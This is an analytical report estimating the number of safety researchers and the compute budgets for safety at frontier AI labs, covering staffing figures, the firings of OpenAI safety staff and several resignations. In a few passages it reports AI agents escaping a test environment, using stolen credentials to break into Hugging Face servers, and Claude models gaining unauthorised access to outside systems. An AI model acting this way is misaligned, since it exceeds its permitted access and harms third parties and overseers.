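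The narrower counts give much smaller shares. McAleese's 15 people were about 0.5% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees in 2025. Kokotajlo's 16 would have been just under 1% of the 2024 workforce, which was about 1,700 if OpenAI grew steadily between the known totals. Kokotajlo knew his group from the inside, while McAleese was estimating from public sources, so the two counts can't be used to tell whether the team grew or shrank. If it stayed the same size while the company nearly doubled, its share would have fallen by about half in a year.

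### Reorganisations since the testimony

Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

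The merger may help safety researchers, because they would work closer to the people who train the models. But it also makes them harder to count, because a researcher can now move from safety to capability work without leaving Glaese's organisation, and an outsider is unlikely to notice.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risks and cybersecurity. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

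The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams are responsible for the different subjects. The disagreement is over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so Kolter's figure of 200 may not have changed, but counting OpenAI's safety staff team by team might give different totals in June and August.

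### The dismissals and the resignation of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on Thursday 1 October 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 2 October, gives that Thursday as the date, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) places the firings in the week before 9 October. The date is easy to get wrong because some reports begin with the company's fullest public statement, which came on Friday 9 October.

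The background to the firings was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it didn't explain publicly what the information was.

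The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job, but gave him no details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it, NPR reports.

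OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the information was. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), Achiam, who had himself left OpenAI in July, similarly wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved was crucial to whether such a damaging step was justified.

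Three people are 1.5% of a safety staff of 200, but they would be 20% of the 15 researchers McAleese counted. All three worked on safety and alignment teams, so they are the kind of researcher he was counting. Neither percentage includes any effect on the colleagues who stayed. The three wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

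David Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October, two days after the firings, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that he also led the drafting of the current version of the company's framework for severe risks. He called the company's culture "broken" and repeated the charge in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

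Robinson's argument was more about how OpenAI works than how many people it employs. The company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. Robinson thinks this guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals.

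Robinson would probably be in Kolter's 200 but not in McAleese's 15, since he mostly wrote reports and rules. OpenAI could restore its headcount by replacing him, but his experience would be hard to replace. After three and a half years, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". That is plausible, because if OpenAI grew at a steady rate, it had fewer than 1,000 employees when he joined, and at least three-quarters of the 4,500 people there in March 2026 had arrived after him.

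## How many safety researchers does Anthropic employ?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of their early hires came from the AI safety community. The company had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and had sold shares to the public, as Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

| Date | Employees |
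|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

The first two figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated article that appears to describe 2023. The last two come from the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, reports a consistent account from Dario Amodei, who said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to about 950 in less than a year.

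When a company grows this fast, safety researchers can become a smaller share of its staff even as their number rises. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, when McAleese estimated that 40 of them, or 2%, were full-time technical safety researchers. To keep the share at 2% a year later, Anthropic would have needed 106 safety researchers. If it had doubled the number to 80, the share would still have fallen to 1.5%.

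The growth may have been less steady than that. Olson put the workforce at roughly 2,000 in early 2026, but steady growth would have brought it to about 3,000 by then. Either her number was some months old or Anthropic did most of its hiring in 2026. If most of the hiring came in 2026, the 40 people were somewhat more than 2% of the company in 2025, and the safety teams would have had to grow even faster to keep up with the company.

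### Which teams do safety research?

Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams both do work that meets a strict definition of technical safety research, and alignment is the clearest case. Besides training and testing Claude, the alignment team investigates why models misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment* page features an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Finding out why a model did that meets the definition because it adds to knowledge of how models misbehave. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

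The alignment researchers also design the "persona" that Anthropic wants Claude to have, which makes it harder to decide who counts as a technical safety researcher. Joe Carlsmith led a team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that studied the likely impact of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the "constitution" that describes it, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). How a model should behave is central to alignment, but much of the work may be closer to philosophy and drafting than to experiment. At OpenAI, a model policy team writes the equivalent document, so someone counting by team could easily include a person with this job at Anthropic but leave out a person with the same job at OpenAI.

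Only some of the Frontier Red Team's work is research on model behaviour. Designing tests of what models can do qualifies, but the work featured on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also includes a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software and a study of how language models can help prove that programs are correct. These are useful defences against attackers who have AI, but they aren't studies of whether a model behaves as intended, so a strict count of safety researchers would include only some of the team, or only part of their time.

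Safeguards is harder to divide because so many kinds of people work there. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising in July 2026 for analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. An expert on nuclear materials who decides which questions Claude should refuse is doing safety work that few machine-learning researchers could do, but this counts as technical safety research only if the expert also develops new ways to test or train the model. The engineers who built the automated attack on Anthropic's own biological-weapons filters do count as technical safety researchers, and they may well work alongside these analysts.

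Most of the Societal Impacts team's work falls outside the definition because it is about users. For example, the team asked nearly 81,000 users what they want from AI and what they fear, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. Its study of how much autonomy AI agents have in practice is an exception because it is partly about the agents. The team also turns some of its findings into new evaluations and changes to Claude's behaviour. A strict count might include a handful of its members.

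### How many people is that?

The numbers on Anthropic's research pages for these teams are counts of posts, not staff. Alignment has 51, the Frontier Red Team 38, Interpretability 35 and Societal Impacts 25, out of 221 posts across seven research areas. Alignment and interpretability together account for 39% of the posts, although McAleese's 40 people were about 2% of the staff. Publishing is a much larger part of a safety researcher's job than of most other jobs at the company, so the share of posts greatly overstates the safety teams' share of staff.

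Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one of its two main public documents of October 2026, gives a total of about 5,300 employees, but EconoTimes reports no breakdown by function. The filing's cover presents the commitment to AI safety as a matter of governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' interests against the public benefit, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This affects who decides how much safety research to do, but doesn't show how many people do it. The web page introducing the other document, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), lists the company's aims and has no staff figures.

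The three measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026 to help outsiders follow AI development don't include staff numbers either. They cover how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

McAleese's estimate of 40 is therefore still the best starting point, even though it is more than a year old and he thought it might be too low. The table updates it to September 2026 under different assumptions. The columns use the same allowance for missed people as before.

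| Growth after September 2025 | McAleese missed nobody | True number 50% higher | True number 100% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 21% a year, his rate for the whole field | 48 | 73 | 97 |
| As fast as Anthropic's whole workforce | 106 | 159 | 212 |

The bottom row's figure of 212 safety researchers is probably too high. Anthropic added about 3,300 people that year, and research of every kind made up only 12% of its openings in March 2026. If hiring matched those openings, about 400 of the new people went into research. Growing from 80 safety researchers to 212 would have required about a third of those research hires, at a company also trying to build stronger models than its rivals. The 21% rate is probably too low for a rich company that is expanding its teams. A total of around 100, or about 2% of the workforce, seems more likely than 200.

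The range for OpenAI was 60 to 120, but it isn't fully comparable with the Anthropic figure. OpenAI's range allows for many researchers in safeguards and evaluations, while McAleese's method probably misses many of the people who do that work at Anthropic. His own estimates, which use the same method for both companies, were 40 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore probably has more safety researchers under the strict definition, even though it has fewer employees than OpenAI was planning to have by the end of 2026.

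A count of Anthropic's safety employees could soon become less meaningful, because the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would do safety work inside Anthropic but be employed by other organisations. Under the OECD's rules, they would be listed separately as external staff, but an outsider looking at LinkedIn profiles would have no reason to connect them with Anthropic.

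### What the resignations change

The most famous resignation from Anthropic did not change its number of safety researchers. Jacob Coxon left in September 2026 and warned, in a post that drew 159 million views, that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Coxon was therefore a capability researcher, and his departure, if anything, slightly raised the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety.

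Joe Benton's departure in late August got much less attention, but it does change the count. He worked on the safety team, where Hubinger managed him, and left to join METR. In McAleese's dataset, a move like this shifts one person from Anthropic's 40 to METR's 31, so the field's total stays the same. If METR supplies some of the embedded evaluators, a researcher could leave Anthropic's safety team and still check Anthropic's models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. His view is useful because he worked on one of these companies' safety teams, but he doesn't give the team's size or budget.

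Mrinank Sharma, a safeguards researcher, had resigned in February 2026. Two departures in seven months would be about 2% of a group of 100, and Anthropic could replace that many people in a few weeks at the rate it was hiring. Two departures are too few to show that safety researchers were leaving faster than other employees. In 2024, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had lost nearly half of a group of 30. Nobody has reported a similar loss at Anthropic.

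### Is safety everyone's job at Anthropic?

Counting only specialists would miss a lot of safety work if it is spread through the whole company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said at the Nasdaq on the day of the share sale that the company was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. If each of the roughly 5,200 employees outside the safety teams spent two hours of a 40-hour week on safety, that would add 260 full-time equivalents, more than the highest estimate in the table.

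There is good evidence that concern about safety extends well beyond the specialists. Coxon worked on pretraining and cared enough about safety to resign. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He did not say that OpenAI's staff understood the risks well. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees at AI developers were more concerned. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Olson had found only about 373 safety staff at four labs in March, so most of the signatories probably had other jobs, even allowing for some hiring since then and for signatories from Meta, which she didn't include.

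But not everyone who worries about AI works on its safety. Coxon, for example, understood the danger and spent his working week making models more capable.

Some of Anthropic's safety procedures involve everyone at the company. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the goals of its safety work and whether it has met them. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe three ways for any employee to raise a concern: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting that the company has broken its own safety policy. These probably help worried engineers get a hearing, but they take up very little of anyone's time, so they aren't a reason to count every employee as a safety researcher.

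In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and support for state regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the choices were costly, and thinks the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. The list is evidence about leadership's priorities but little about how the other 5,200 people spend their time, because a delay can make the public safer without anyone doing extra research.

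The evidence on the other side is also rather thin. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Ivan Vendrov, who worked there in 2022 and 2023, now calls it "a massive organization with many silos and secrets" in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). If he is right, a safety researcher's findings may not reach the people who could use them. But he says he has very little idea what happens there today. About 6% of Anthropic's compute goes to safety, which is low for a company where everybody is supposed to be working on safety, although plenty of useful safety work needs little compute.

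Time records would settle the matter, and Anthropic could publish a summary of them without revealing secrets. Author lists are easier to check. If people from pretraining and product teams regularly appeared on Anthropic's safety papers, that would support the claim, but the claim would look weak if nearly every author came from alignment or interpretability.

In 2026, Anthropic took steps to pause some training while it investigated incidents in which its models had acted without permission, Nolan reported in September. A pause frees up capability researchers, so how they spent it is another test of whether safety is a shared job at Anthropic. It is shared, at least in an emergency, if many of them helped with the investigation, but it belongs to the specialists if they mostly worked on the next model.

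## How many work at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers?

Google DeepMind has come closer than OpenAI or Anthropic to giving a count of its safety researchers. In August 2024 its main safety team summarised its recent work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post on the Alignment Forum. When a reader asked in the comments how big the team was, a co-author replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on who is counted as part of the team.

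The range of 30 to 50 people covers two groups. AGI Alignment works on problems such as interpretability and scalable oversight. Frontier Safety runs dangerous-capability evaluations and develops Google's framework for severe risks. Nearly all of this work meets a strict definition of technical safety research. The estimate came from someone who knew who was on the team, so the gap between the two figures comes from the definition.

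### How DeepMind's team grew

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, according to Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). The current team grew out of two earlier teams, which recruited together in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*.

According to the August 2024 post, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in about the first seven months of 2024. Given its size of 30 to 50 people by then, it had about 22 to 36 members at the start of 2024 and 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. McAleese's estimate for DeepMind in 2022 was 10, so he was probably already missing people there.

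These numbers can also be used to check the estimate for OpenAI. Shah wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI's safety team had probably been about as big as DeepMind's before people started to leave. Kokotajlo, who worked at a different company from Shah, counted roughly 30 people at OpenAI in early 2024, which is within the range of 22 to 36.

DeepMind's team grew much faster than McAleese's figure of 21% a year for the whole field, but the field-wide rate is a poor guide to hiring at individual labs. The team's published growth rates end in August 2024.

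### DeepMind since 2024

McAleese estimated that the team had 30 people in September 2025, but the reader who told McAleese it had passed 40 was probably closer. Thirty is the bottom of a range that was already a year old, so it could be right only under the narrowest definition of the team, and only if the team had since stopped growing. But Shah was recruiting in February 2025 and described people as "by far our biggest resource bottleneck".

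The team published two accounts of its work in July 2026, and neither gives a headcount. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven areas of research. One relatively new area, "deep alignment", aims to improve the alignment of current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to future systems. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* mentions stress testing as another recent addition. New areas suggest growth, but a team can also staff them by moving people from older ones. The interpretability researchers, for example, shifted most of their effort away from one technique, sparse autoencoders, after mainly negative results.

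If the team didn't grow after August 2024, it still had 30 to 50 people in July 2026. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, it would have had 43 to 72, and at its own 2023 rate of 39%, 56 to 94. The middle range of 43 to 72 seems most likely. Shah warned in 2025 that if a team expands by more than about 25% in a short time, an extra person can do more harm than good. The team also loses people. According to the 2026 advert, former members are at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

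A total of 43 to 72 is below the estimate of around 100 for Anthropic, which fits Shah's remark that Anthropic's safety team was probably "substantially larger" than his own.

### Which Google teams are outside the count?

The safety team was part of a larger safety organisation in 2024. Gemini Safety trained the Gemini models of the time to behave safely, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on ways to represent people with different values and viewpoints. The range of 30 to 50 also excluded people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick).

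Some of these people are technical safety researchers. Developing a method for training a model to respect several sets of values is research on how models behave, and so is most work on robustness. Gemini Safety is more mixed. A member of the safety team said in the same thread that Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red teaming (using software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave). DeepMind usually didn't publish this work because it mainly applied existing techniques. The OECD's test would class that as production work. But the same person said there was no sharp line between the two teams, and *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* advertises jobs at both.

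The line has blurred further since then. The safety team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the dangers of future systems. Its deep alignment researchers now try to get their methods into released models by working closely with the Gemini teams.

Frontier Safety has changed even more. In 2024 the safety team did much of this work itself, but Shah and Farquhar write that it is now "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". One example is the probes that help detect misuse of Gemini from its internal activity. Interpretability researchers worked on the probes, but engineers who weren't safety researchers also contributed, by changing many parts of Google's infrastructure so the probes could be installed.

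Sources disagree on how Google DeepMind's safety work is organised. Unsourced notes that g-leech (2025) posted online in December 2025 list Frontier Safety separately from the AGI Safety and Alignment team, and include banning accounts among its tasks. Shah and Farquhar treat Frontier Safety as one of their team's areas. A headcount of the team based on the notes would therefore be lower than one based on Shah and Farquhar, even with the same people working at Google.

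The estimate of 43 to 72 covers one team, so Google's total must be higher. It's impossible to say how much higher without figures for Gemini Safety and the other groups.

### xAI's team of two or three

xAI's AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in early February 2026. The investigation cites two unnamed people. *The Independent* repeated the figure, and by March it had appeared in Mentat's summary of Olson's column. These reports probably all rely on the same two people, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

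The investigation describes a team responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons. Several other groups did work that a broad count would include:

- Safety teams at X, the social network that Musk also owns, warned managers that Grok's image tools could produce illegal sexual images.
- Hundreds of "AI tutors" labelled Grok's answers to improve them.
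- A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour.

OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 67 to 100 times as many as xAI's, but that is a much broader count. Siddiqui and colleagues make a fairer comparison, with the "dozens of staffers on similar teams" at OpenAI and other rivals. If "dozens" means 30 to 60, the rivals' teams were 10 to 30 times as big as xAI's.

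Neither xAI nor Musk responded to the *Post*'s detailed request for comment. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk answered criticism of xAI's safety staffing by saying that safety teams are powerless, exist to reassure outsiders, and are unnecessary because safety is everyone's job. He did not dispute the number of safety staff in that answer, as summarised.

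The claim that safety is everyone's job looks weaker at xAI than at Anthropic. Two people told the *Post* that X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. No court has tested his account, but a trial could produce sworn testimony about xAI's safety staff, as Musk's lawsuit did for OpenAI.

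### Did the SpaceX takeover change anything?

SpaceX had bought xAI by the time the *Post* investigation appeared, so the figure of two or three describes the company before the takeover. The safety team from that period may no longer exist. Three of the senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led both research and safety, announced his own departure on 10 February 2026. Mowshowitz writes that the former safety team has left.

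A former xAI employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In context, this is a complaint about how xAI built Grok, not a claim that the company had no safety researchers. Musk said some of the departures from xAI were part of a reorganisation to make the company faster.

xAI was also hiring. After Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people in January, the company tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team and advertised several new safety jobs. One was for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and material that endangers children. That is safeguards work, so filling the job would raise a broad count of safety staff but might leave the number of safety researchers unchanged. Another was for a manager to handle requests from the police,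 who wouldn't be a researcher under any definition.

By mid-2026 there was little public sign of a new safety team at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there as of 3 June. xAI hadn't answered the institute's survey, so the finding rests on public material and could have missed a team that published nothing. Still, if xAI had a substantial team, it could easily have said so.

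Somebody at xAI appears to work on safety. xAI (2025) has a framework for handling catastrophic risks, last updated on 30 December 2025, though two or three people could write such a document. The safeguards on Grok 4.7, which SpaceX released in September 2026, are better evidence. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports SpaceX's claim that the model set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. The people who built those safeguards could be new safety staff or the engineers who trained the model.

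### Meta's new safety group

McAleese lists five full-time researchers in the alignment and safety group at Meta's superintelligence lab, and dates the group to 2025. He counted it in its first year, before it had much time to publish anything he could find, so five is even less certain than his figures for older teams. Adding the same 50 to 100% for people he missed would give eight to ten members, not including any later hires.

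Meta also has safety staff outside this group, and had some before the group existed. Siddiqui and colleagues quote David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023. By 2026 the company had published a detailed safety framework and was paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta needs people to run the framework's tests and assess the reported flaws, and those people may well work in other departments.

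Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI and much of the reporting on xAI came from former employees. Former Meta employees may be less willing to talk. The institute reports that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars people from criticising the company. Someone who reveals that a safety team is tiny could easily be accused of breaking it.

### The Chinese developers

McAleese and Olson don't include any Chinese company in their counts, so the number of safety researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and their competitors is unknown rather than zero. McAleese's main Chinese entry on the technical side is a 10-person research group at Peking University. An English-speaking outsider is likely to find far fewer team pages and profiles for a company in Beijing or Hangzhou than for one in San Francisco.

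At least two Chinese developers employ people to work on safety. Alibaba divides the work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Qwen team is more likely to include technical safety researchers, since security teams spend much of their time protecting systems and moderating content.

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to answer the institute's survey. It reported having an emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least four full-time staff, or fewer if engineers with other jobs were on call from home. These people respond to incidents, and we can't tell from the roster whether any of them also do research. Z.ai also said it had an internal plan for keeping very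 advanced AI under control, but hadn't published it because the field was changing so fast.

Less is known about DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey and has no published safety framework, and Moonshot wasn't among the nine companies reviewed. The institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules in China. If so, many of their safety staff may be making sure products comply with those rules, which usually isn't research.

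Published papers can help a little. Someone who lists DeepSeek as their employer on several safety papers probably does safety research there, so counting such people gives a minimum. Counting every author would give far too high a number. At DeepMind, around 10 members of the safety team supervised about 50 outside researchers over a year, and together they produced about 25 papers. Crediting all those authors to DeepMind would have given a count of about 60 instead of 10. Counting every author would cause the same problem for Chinese companies that write papers with universities.

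The number of safety papers a lab publishes isn't a reliable guide to the size of its team either. Shah noted that DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, even though he thought Anthropic's team was much larger. A Chinese lab with few safety papers could therefore have a small team, or a larger one that mostly works on the lab's products.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, is better placed than most outsiders to improve on this because its staff can read Chinese-language papers, job adverts and company reports, and can ask the developers directly. A reader's request led to DeepMind's range of 30 to 50, the best figure for any company in this table.

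| Developer | Figure | Date | Source | What it counts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | August 2024 | A member of the team | AGI alignment and Frontier Safety | Good, but old |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety researchers | Probably too low |
| Google DeepMind | more than 40 | 2025 | A reader of McAleese's post | The safety team | Plausible, but with no method given |
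| Google DeepMind | 43 to 72 | July 2026 | The 2024 range plus 21% growth a year | The same groups as in 2024 | Rough |
| Meta | 5 | September 2025 | McAleese | One new group in the superintelligence lab | Weak, and probably too low |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | Two unnamed people, in Siddiqui and colleagues | The team for preventing major harms | Fair for 2025, but out of date |
| xAI under SpaceX | Unknown | June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Public signs of a safety team | Found no meaningful team, but this isn't a headcount |
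| Alibaba | Unknown | June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | – | Has safety staff in two teams |
| Z.ai | Unknown | June 2026 | Its own survey answers | – | Has incident staff; researchers unclear |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | – | – | – | Missing data, not zero |
| Moonshot | Unknown | – | – | – | Missing data, not zero |

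## How much money and computing power do labs spend on their own safety research?

No frontier lab is known to have published its safety budget in dollars. Anthropic has come closest, by estimating the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week of July 2026. Multiplying that share by the company's spending on research compute gives a rough safety budget. Staff pay is only a small part of that budget.

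### Compute costs more than people

AI companies pay some of the highest salaries in technology, but they spend more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI reported in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* (February 2026) that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The table gives Epoch AI's figures in millions of dollars.

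| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish when they sold shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. The reports put its gross margin at 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so Epoch AI counted the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of running models for customers.

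Minimax spent three times as much on R&D compute alone as on staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. Anthropic's ratio was at least 1.4, and probably a good deal higher, because the $2.9 billion counted as staff costs also includes other expenses.

Labs use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with about $500 million going to final training runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A safety researcher who wants to try a new training method is therefore competing for chips mainly with colleagues' experiments rather than with the training run for the next big model.

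### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower, because the R&D figure excludes the chips that serve customers.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that the company didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers (the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers). The rule on mixed work is close to the one Dean and Larsen propose, and it could leave a lot of safety research uncounted. If mixed work took another 6% of R&D compute, a lab that counted it as safety could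 report 12% instead of 6% for the same work.

Leaving out the classifiers makes sense for a research budget, but it omits safety work that is expensive and uses very few people. Anthropic also has a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do inside the company. In August, it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read roughly the 50 most urgent. It's unclear whether the 6% includes any of the compute for these two systems.

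Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. But final training runs can't explain much of the gap. If they took 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, excluding them would raise the safety share only from 6% to 6.7%. For differences in compute needs to explain the rest, capability experiments would also have to need more compute than safety experiments. They may well need more, since many of them involve training models at several sizes. It would help to know how often Anthropic turns down its safety researchers' requests for compute, and whether it turns down capability researchers as often.

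The measurement is rough because, as Gan notes, it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that week would have made the safety share unusually low, and in a quiet week the share could have been much higher. Anthropic describes the method as a prototype and says that comparing labs would need a common method and independent checks. In its introduction to the measurements, Anthropic also says it expects the numbers to shift if the labs agree to slow down together.

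Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 says safety received about 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carries out, which would mean that safety research at Anthropic relies on AI agents more heavily than capability research does. EconoTimes says AI-driven work made up about 12% of all R&D compute. The budget below uses only the 6% figure, on which both reports agree.

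### How much does Anthropic spend on R&D compute?

Converting the 6% into dollars requires knowing what Anthropic's R&D compute costs. The prospectus for its share sale provides part of that information. According to Gan, the filing puts compute and infrastructure expense at $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion a year later. According to You, it was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The week that Anthropic measured was in that third quarter, when spending was running at close to $40 billion a year.

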